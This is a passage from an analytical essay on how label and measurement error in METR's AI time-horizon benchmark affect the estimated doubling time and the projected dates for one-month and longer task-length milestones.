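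The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has the same problem because each benchmark contains error. Naam criticises forecasts that use the index to estimate METR horizons. If analysts fit a line to older models and extend it to newer, stronger ones, noise in the index makes the newer models' estimated horizons too short. Such estimates are still much longer than the horizon OpenAI sees on its own work, and noise in the index can't explain this gap because, if anything, it makes the gap smaller.

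A forecaster who wants a date might also put horizon on the horizontal axis and regress release date on it. The slope then gives the doubling time directly, but it is the covariance divided by the variance of log2 H, which includes the measurement error. The two methods are related by

D from regressing date on horizon = R² × D from regressing horizon on date

where R² is the share of the variance in log horizon that the trend explains. With an R² of 0.9, a doubling time of 131 days becomes 118 days. The reversed regression makes progress look faster because it treats all scatter around the line as if it were in the dates.

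### Carrying label error through to the trend

In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how much label error matters. The reanalysis allowed for three sources of error that METR's intervals leave out: the small number of successful attempts, the discarded failures, and the rough estimates for tasks that no one completed. It carried that uncertainty through the success curves and horizons to the trend.

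Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. If that width is measured on a logarithmic scale, label error adds about 30% to the variance that METR already reports. The added uncertainty is small compared with the error in any one label, because each horizon depends on many tasks whose errors partly cancel.

Shared errors don't cancel, so a systematic error in the labels moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

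ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest's by 47%, the gap between them would grow by only 0.2 doublings. Over a trend of 13 doublings, that would change the doubling time by about 1.5%.

By comparison, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% either way, mostly because of the choice of tasks. Label error of the kinds ErnestScribbler tested therefore adds less uncertainty about the rate of progress than the choice of tasks does. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people timed the harder tasks, which would change the slope because the error would vary with task length.

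Moss's 95% interval for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, is about as wide as METR's. It also leaves out label error. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that allowing for random label error wouldn't widen the interval much, but they provide little evidence about errors that depend on task length.

### Changing the tasks

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 moved the recent doubling time by more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

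| Period | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, current suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | none |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

The first row is a weak test because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the current suite and used their old horizons in both trends. Those three models cover the first four years, so keeping their horizons fixed limits how much the slope can change.

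The estimated trend since 2023 is steeper on the current suite than on the first because GPT-4's horizon fell and GPT-5's rose. On the first suite, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings. On the current suite, their horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes, a difference of 5.9 doublings. Each change accounts for about half of the extra 1.3 doublings.

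The estimate for the period since 2023 moved almost to the edge of its old 95% interval, which ran from 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but about two thirds of the current tasks come from the first suite, so chance alone would normally produce a smaller change. This fits METR's explanation that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. But the comparison isn't exact, because the old and new trends use slightly different sets of models.

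METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks, and it doesn't separate the effect of those revisions from that of the new tasks. The labels of long tasks became less reliable overall. METR had timed people on 43% of the tasks of eight hours or more in the first suite, and on 16% in the current one.

Overestimated long tasks are probably not the main reason the trend steepened. If they were, the horizon of the strongest model, Opus 4.5, should have risen the most, but it rose by 11%, compared with 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5. However, Opus 4.5's first estimate was very uncertain and may have been too high, which would hide part of a real increase.

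### The long range and the recent years

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, argues that METR's wide range of task lengths limits how much labelling errors can change the estimated slope. If the longest tasks were labelled twice as long as they should be relative to the shortest, the true range would be 12.3 doublings instead of 13.3, and the true doubling time would be only 8% longer than measured. In METR's January note, Kwa also points out that adding independent noise to the baseline times had minimal effect on the results.

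Kwa adds that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. This is true of a line fitted to many models, but a line drawn only through GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 would give a doubling time of about 163 days with the shorter horizon and 196 days with the longer one.

Cunningham is concerned that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. This is compatible with Kwa's argument, which applies to a different period. An error of one doubling has little effect on the rate estimated from a trend of 13 doublings, but a large effect when the trend covers only two or three.

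The table uses METR's horizons on the current suite to show how label error could change the estimated doubling time. Each row gives the average doubling time from an earlier model's release to that of Opus 4.5, whose measured horizon is 320 minutes. The last two columns assume that label error made Opus 4.5's horizon double or half what it should be, relative to the earlier model's.

| Starting model | Measured doublings | Doubling time as measured | If Opus 4.5's horizon is twice too long | If it is twice too short |
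|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 min) | 6.5 | 151 days | 179 days | 131 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (5 min) | 6.0 | 93 days | 112 days | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 min) | 2.4 | 113 days | 193 days | 80 days |

The acceleration since 2024 is too large for label error to explain by itself. Measured horizons doubled six times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, but at the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days they would have doubled only 2.9 times. To account for the other 3.1 doublings, the labels near Opus 4.5's horizon would have to be inflated about nine times as much as those near GPT-4o's. METR's noise figures suggest that even a single estimate is rarely that far off, and many tasks of a few hours have real baselines, so a ninefold error across all of these tasks is very unlikely.

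Cunningham's concern is much stronger for 2025 alone. METR measured 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, while the long-run pace would have given 1.4. A twofold relative error in the labels would remove the difference. That is a large error for a whole group of tasks, but it is not implausible when most of the longest labels are estimates.

METR's noise correction gives a rough idea of how much measurement error is likely to change the estimated rate of progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the measured horizon grew from 1 hour to 12 hours in just under a year, doubling about every 97 days. Correcting the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes lengthens the doubling time by 22%, to 118 days. When the trend starts from GPT-4o, the correction lengthens the doubling time by 10%, from 88 to 97 days. Both results depend on correcting a single model's horizon and on METR's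 assumption that the error is classical, and they don't allow for experts who consistently overestimate task lengths.

The 80% horizon is a partial check on the estimated rate of progress because label noise lowers it fairly consistently across models. Much of the resulting error therefore affects the level of the trend and not its slope. METR's figures imply that the 80% horizon rose from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is 2.2 doublings, compared with 3.6 for the 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two models on different suites and with slightly different fitting programs.

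Commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* also noticed that 50% horizons have recently grown faster than 80% horizons. One pointed out that the two had previously grown at the same rate, and another that Opus 4.6 lies almost on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. One reader's friend took this as evidence that noise is inflating the newest 50% horizons, and a commenter reported that some METR staff agreed. The newest models could instead have improved more on hard tasks than in reliability on easy ones, so the divergence isn't proof of measurement error. METR's noise correction reduces the ratio between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons from about 10 to about 6, still above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of about 4.

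Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for the period since 2024. Label error and the choice of tasks could account for the difference, so the two figures are weak evidence on whether progress slowed during 2026.

### Checks that use other benchmarks

Other benchmarks can help show whether METR's recent pace is specific to its own tasks. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming problems, and found them doubling every two to six months. Horizons on its own suite had been doubling about every four months since 2024, so that pace wasn't an outlier.

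Witkin replied in Transformer that these benchmarks aren't independent checks, because many of their time labels are also guesses by annotators, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This is a fair objection to counting each benchmark as separate evidence. But shared labeling errors would explain a shared rate of growth only if annotators on each benchmark overestimated long tasks more than short ones, because overestimating every task by the same factor would leave the doubling times unchanged.

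According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, the Epoch Capabilities Index's rate of increase also roughly doubled in early 2024. Errors in METR's labels can't have caused that, because the index is based only on which benchmarks models do well on and doesn't use human times.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's own data also indicates that the trend probably gives a reasonable picture of how fast ability has grown, because METR's published horizons closely match the abilities they estimated. The leading models' horizons passed through the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes from early 2023 to late 2024, which could have made the trend look too steep. But METR's success curves assume a straight line, which largely hides that stretch.

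The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds it on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. It finds no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models have no external tools, but that benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

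More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic in which METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Progress measured on the Epoch index doesn't depend on METR's task-length labels, but the period is only about a year, so the estimated rate is very uncertain.

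## How far does measurement error move or widen a projected date?

An error in the starting horizon (H0) moves every projected date by the same number of months, while an error in the doubling time (D) moves distant dates further than near ones. Both results follow from the date formula, t* = t0 + D·log2(H*/H0).

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported figures that give a starting horizon (H0) of 27 hours and a doubling time (D) of 3.6 months. A horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, is 2.6 doublings away. These take about 9.5 months, so the projected date is September 2027. A horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one working year, is 6.2 doublings away. These take about 22 months, so the projected date is roughly October 2028.

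Both dates use the month of METR's report as t0, but strictly t0 should be the release date of the model with the 27-hour horizon. If that model came out two months before the report, both dates would be two months earlier.

### Errors in the starting horizon

Suppose the best model's true horizon is H0/k instead of H0. The number of doublings left rises by log2(k), so the date moves by

D·log2(k)

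The milestone H* doesn't appear in this expression, so the delay is the same whether the milestone is a working month or a working year. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic labelling error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which take about 4.3 months at the current pace and would take about 8.4 months at METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time.

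The table converts several possible errors into months. The first three come from METR (2026): its noise correction for Claude Opus 4.6, its estimate for that model without the public tasks, and the factor of two it attributes to the choice of tasks.

| Error in the starting horizon | Doublings | Shift if D is 3.6 months | Shift if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise (12 h becomes 7.6 h) | 0.65 | 2.3 months | 4.6 months |
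| Public tasks (12 h becomes 7.2 h) | 0.74 | 2.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Choice of tasks (factor of 2) | 1.0 | 3.6 months | 7.0 months |
| Systematic label error (factor of 2.3) | 1.2 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| Factor of 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |

The last row shows why METR said in 2025 that a tenfold error in its measurements would change the arrival date by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. At the current pace, the same error would change the date by one year.

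### Errors in the doubling time

If the true doubling time differs from the estimate by ΔD, the date moves by ΔD multiplied by the number of doublings left. A 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months moves the 167-hour date by about 1 month and the 2,000-hour date by about 2.2 months. The largest change in doubling time across ErnestScribbler's variations was 10%.

Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR's new suite in January 2026 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That difference adds up to about 3 months over 2.6 doublings and about 7 months over 6.2.

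When 12 doublings remain, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the projected date as far as a 2.3-fold error in the starting horizon. Starting from 27 hours, 12 doublings lead to about 110,000 hours, or 55 working years. For nearer milestones, with errors of these sizes, the error in the starting horizon moves the date more.

### When one mistake causes both errors

In its remark about a tenfold error, METR assumes that every model's horizon is wrong by the same factor. If only the newest models' horizons are wrong, the slope of the trend line also changes.

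*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the conference version of METR's original paper, gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 one of 110 minutes. A line through those two points alone has a doubling time of 6.3 months and reaches 167 hours about 41 months after o3's release. If o3's true horizon were 11 minutes, the doubling time would be 8.9 months and the line would reach 167 hours 87 months after release. The tenfold overestimate would therefore make the projected date nearly four years too early.

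Errors that grow gradually with task length work the same way. Suppose METR's labels are right for one-minute tasks but grow in proportion to the true length raised to the power 1.1, so they are increasingly too long for longer tasks. The true doubling time would then be 10% longer than the measured one, which alone would delay the 2,000-hour date by 2.2 months. Labels of around 27 hours would also be about twice the true length, so the best model's true horizon would be just under 14 hours. With both corrections, the milestone would be 28.4 months away instead of 22.4, a delay nearly three times as long as the one from the doubling time alone.

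### Starting from a single model

Forecasters often take H0 from the newest model, whose horizon is usually the least certain. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months from the model's release in February 2026, they reach one month in March 2027 using the estimate, August 2027 using the lower end of the interval, and July 2026 using the upper end. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, so the dates span about 13 months. In November 2026, four months after the earliest of these dates, METR's best figure was still 27 hours.

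The measurement error in METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6 is slightly larger than the uncertainty in Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the best horizon at the end of 2026. Cotra put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40, a range of 1.4 doublings. If METR's interval followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the matching 60% range would be about 1.6 doublings.

Cotra soon decided that her forecast was too cautious, partly because of the 12-hour estimate. In November, METR's estimate was 27 hours, close to her median of 24. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks, but it suggests that one noisy result was a poor reason to abandon the forecast.

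A forecaster can reduce this problem by starting from the fitted trend line instead of the newest point. If 11 models are spread evenly over 2.7 years and each has an independent error of a factor of two either way (a standard error of 0.51 doublings), the line's height at the newest model has a standard error of 0.29 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this cuts the standard error of the starting point from 1.8 months to about 1 month.

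Starting a projection from the trend line gives too late a date if the newest model really is above the old trend. o3 was significantly above the trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted. Starting from o3, with their doubling time of 207 days, gives a one-month horizon in December 2028, while their central estimate was mid-2029.

Adding long tasks reduces the error in a projected date, whichever starting point the forecaster uses. When METR enlarged its suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, this error could have made a forecast from that model about 7.5 months too late before the change, but only about 4.3 months too late after it.

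### Why date intervals are lopsided

The time to the milestone, in years, is the number of doublings left divided by the number of doublings per year. If the doubling rate is 20% higher than estimated, the time is a sixth shorter, and if it is 20% lower, the time is a quarter longer.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is a rate of 3.33 doublings a year. The table shows how equal errors above and below that rate move the 2,000-hour date.

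| Error in the rate | Doubling time | Time to 2,000 hours | Earlier by up to | Later by up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 3.3 to 4.0 months | 20 to 25 months | 2.0 months | 2.5 months |
| ±20% | 3.0 to 4.5 months | 19 to 28 months | 3.7 months | 5.6 months |
| ±40% | 2.6 to 6.0 months | 16 to 37 months | 6.4 months | 14.9 months |

If the interval for the growth rate includes zero, the interval for the projected date has no upper limit. The rate interval for METR's long-run trend is far from zero, but the interval for a line through three or four recent models could be close to it. A few very slow simulated trends can also make the average date much later than the median, so the median is usually the better single figure to report.

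Error in the starting horizon can skew the range of projected dates toward earlier ones. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon extends much further above the estimate than below it, and a longer horizon means an earlier date. At a fixed doubling time, the milestone could come up to 8.9 months earlier than the estimate implies but only 4.2 months later, based on the ends of that interval. A forecast that starts from a model near the limit of the task suite can therefore have a long early tail, although a forecast many doublings ahead usually has a long late one.

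### Errors that models share

Because all the models attempt the same tasks, a forecaster who treats their errors as independent will get the wrong interval, which may be too wide or too narrow.

If half of the error variance for each of the same 11 models is common to all of them, the standard error of the line's height at the newest model rises from 0.29 to 0.41 doublings, because averaging across models doesn't reduce the common part. The standard error of the slope falls from 0.18 to 0.13 doublings a year, because only the other half of the variance affects the slope. An interval that assumes independent errors is therefore too narrow for milestones up to about 16 months after the newest model and too wide for later ones.

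Luck in the choice of long tasks, by contrast, mainly affects the estimates for the strongest models. If the chosen tasks happen to favor the models, the trend line ends higher and rises more steeply, and both changes make the projected date earlier. Independent errors would rarely combine this way, so intervals that assume independence are probably too narrow, however far away the projected date is.

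A forecaster can't fix this with METR's published intervals for individual models, because those intervals don't show which models' horizons would rise or fall together.

### Simulating all the errors together

A better interval comes from a simulation that varies the labels, tasks and runs together and repeats the whole calculation each time. One round could work like this:

1. Draw a plausible true length for every task, using METR's noise figures for baselines and estimates.
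2. Draw one systematic error for the whole round, such as a factor that lengthens every label or one that grows with task length. Existing data don't show how large these errors are, so the analyst has to choose a range.
3. Draw task families, and then tasks within them, and use the same selection for every model.
4. Draw each model's runs on each selected task.
5. Refit every success curve, then the trend line, and record the date when the line reaches the milestone.

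After 10,000 rounds, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded dates form a 95% interval. The analyst should also report the share of rounds in which the line never reaches the milestone.

Adding random noise to the recorded task-length labels to estimate the effect of measurement error would count the noise twice, because the labels already contain some. In METR's test, the extra noise raised Opus 4.6's horizon by 57%, which would make a forecast based on that model more than two months earlier.

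If the error is classical, the analyst should draw true lengths closer to the suite's average than the labels are. For example, if an expert estimates that a task takes 16 hours, the suite's average task takes 30 minutes and the reliability ratio is 0.89, the draws should centre on about 11 hours. If the error is Berkson, they should centre on 16 hours.

A model's runs on the same task usually agree, and the fourth step has to allow for that. Nguyen and Fithian draw a separate success rate for each pair of model and task, then draw the passes and fails from that rate. Drawing every run directly from the success curve would make the horizons look too precise.

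Computing power shouldn't be an obstacle. According to METR's January 2026 note, reproducing its existing pipeline takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap. Ten thousand rounds with 20 models would take 200,000 fits.

Kwa and colleagues ran a simpler analysis in 2025. They tested the tasks, runs, models, baseline times and fitting choices separately, made 10,000 random changes in each test, and recorded the date when the trend reached 167 hours. Testing each source of error separately shows which matters most, but it can't show how they interact. For example, a selection of tasks that leaves out most of a model's failures moves the date more if the remaining long tasks also have inflated labels.

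Their overall 80% interval was about two years wide, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though the paper's introduction gives the later limit as mid-2031. When they used only the 2024–2025 trend, half of the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that result because it was based on only seven models.

METR's latest figures support the faster trend and put the projected date at September 2027, before the original 80% interval begins. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, and that these two sources accounted for most of their uncertainty.

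### Measurement error and the shape of the trend

All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted an item-response model, which estimates task difficulty and AI ability together, under four assumptions about how ability grows. A linear trend in ability gives a constant doubling time. A quadratic trend speeds up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating trend levels off.

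All four fitted METR's current data about equally well. The saturating trend almost never reached the milestones, but the other three gave these dates for a 50% horizon:

| Trend in ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 to May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 to Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 to Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 to Mar 2032 |
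| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 to Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |

The linear and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for one month of work and 31 months apart for 125 years. The quadratic interval for 125 years extends 17 months before the average date and 27 months after it.

Moss's linear date for a one-month horizon is a year later than the date calculated from METR's figures. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, a trend that starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes reaches 167 working hours in September 2027. The dates differ probably because Moss counts a month as about 730 calendar hours, which would add 2.1 doublings, or nine months. The definition of a milestone can therefore move its date by more than most of the measurement errors in METR's data.

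Moss's intervals treat the human times as known, which Moss says makes them too narrow. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened ErnestScribbler's intervals for horizons by 14%. The same increase would widen Moss's linear-trend interval for the one-month milestone from 14 months to 16. A systematic 2.3-fold label error would also move the date by five months in either direction. Measurement error and the choice of trend are therefore about equally important for the one-month milestone. For the 125-year milestone, the label error still moves the linear-trend date by five months, while the choice of trend moves the date by two and a half years.

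Moss's results at 80% success also show that the effect of a level error depends on the trend. Moss gives separate dates for typical tasks and for randomly chosen ones, on which 80% horizons are much shorter. Using randomly chosen tasks delays both milestones by 20 months under the linear trend, the constant shift that the date formula predicts. Under the quadratic trend, it delays the first milestone by 11 months and the second by 10, because later doublings take less time. Moss says that the choice of tasks changes the dates by no more than about a year, which fits the quadratic results but not the linear ones.

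Existing data can't easily settle which trend is right. A METR researcher who commented on Moss's analysis expected the data back to 2019 to favour a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss added the older models, the four trends still fitted about equally well, although none closely followed a visible bend in the data. Moss also tried a trend that reaches an infinite horizon on a finite date, and the data hardly changed Moss's starting assumption about that date.

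Label noise makes the choice harder because it mostly lengthens the newest models' horizons, which can look like acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may also rise with task length at a different rate beyond 30 hours. If difficulty didn't rise at all between 30 and 167 hours, models would go from a 27-hour horizon to the one-month milestone within weeks. If each doubling in that range took twice as long as before, they would take about 18 months.

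Small changes in doubling time add up over a long forecast. The table shows three forecasts, which all start from a task length of 27 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it in one forecast, the same time in another, and 10% more in the third. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Milestone | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
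|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 8.7 months | 9.5 months | 10.3 months |
| 2,000 hours | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 125 working years | 27 months | 47 months | 90 months |

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months. Some forecasters expect this kind of growth because, they argue, an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on task length.

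The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding, has a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets. Kwa notes in METR's January post that this parameter alone can move the model's date for the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050, and that little data exists to set it. At a doubling time of seven months, the starting horizon would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 billion to move a date by the same 22 years.
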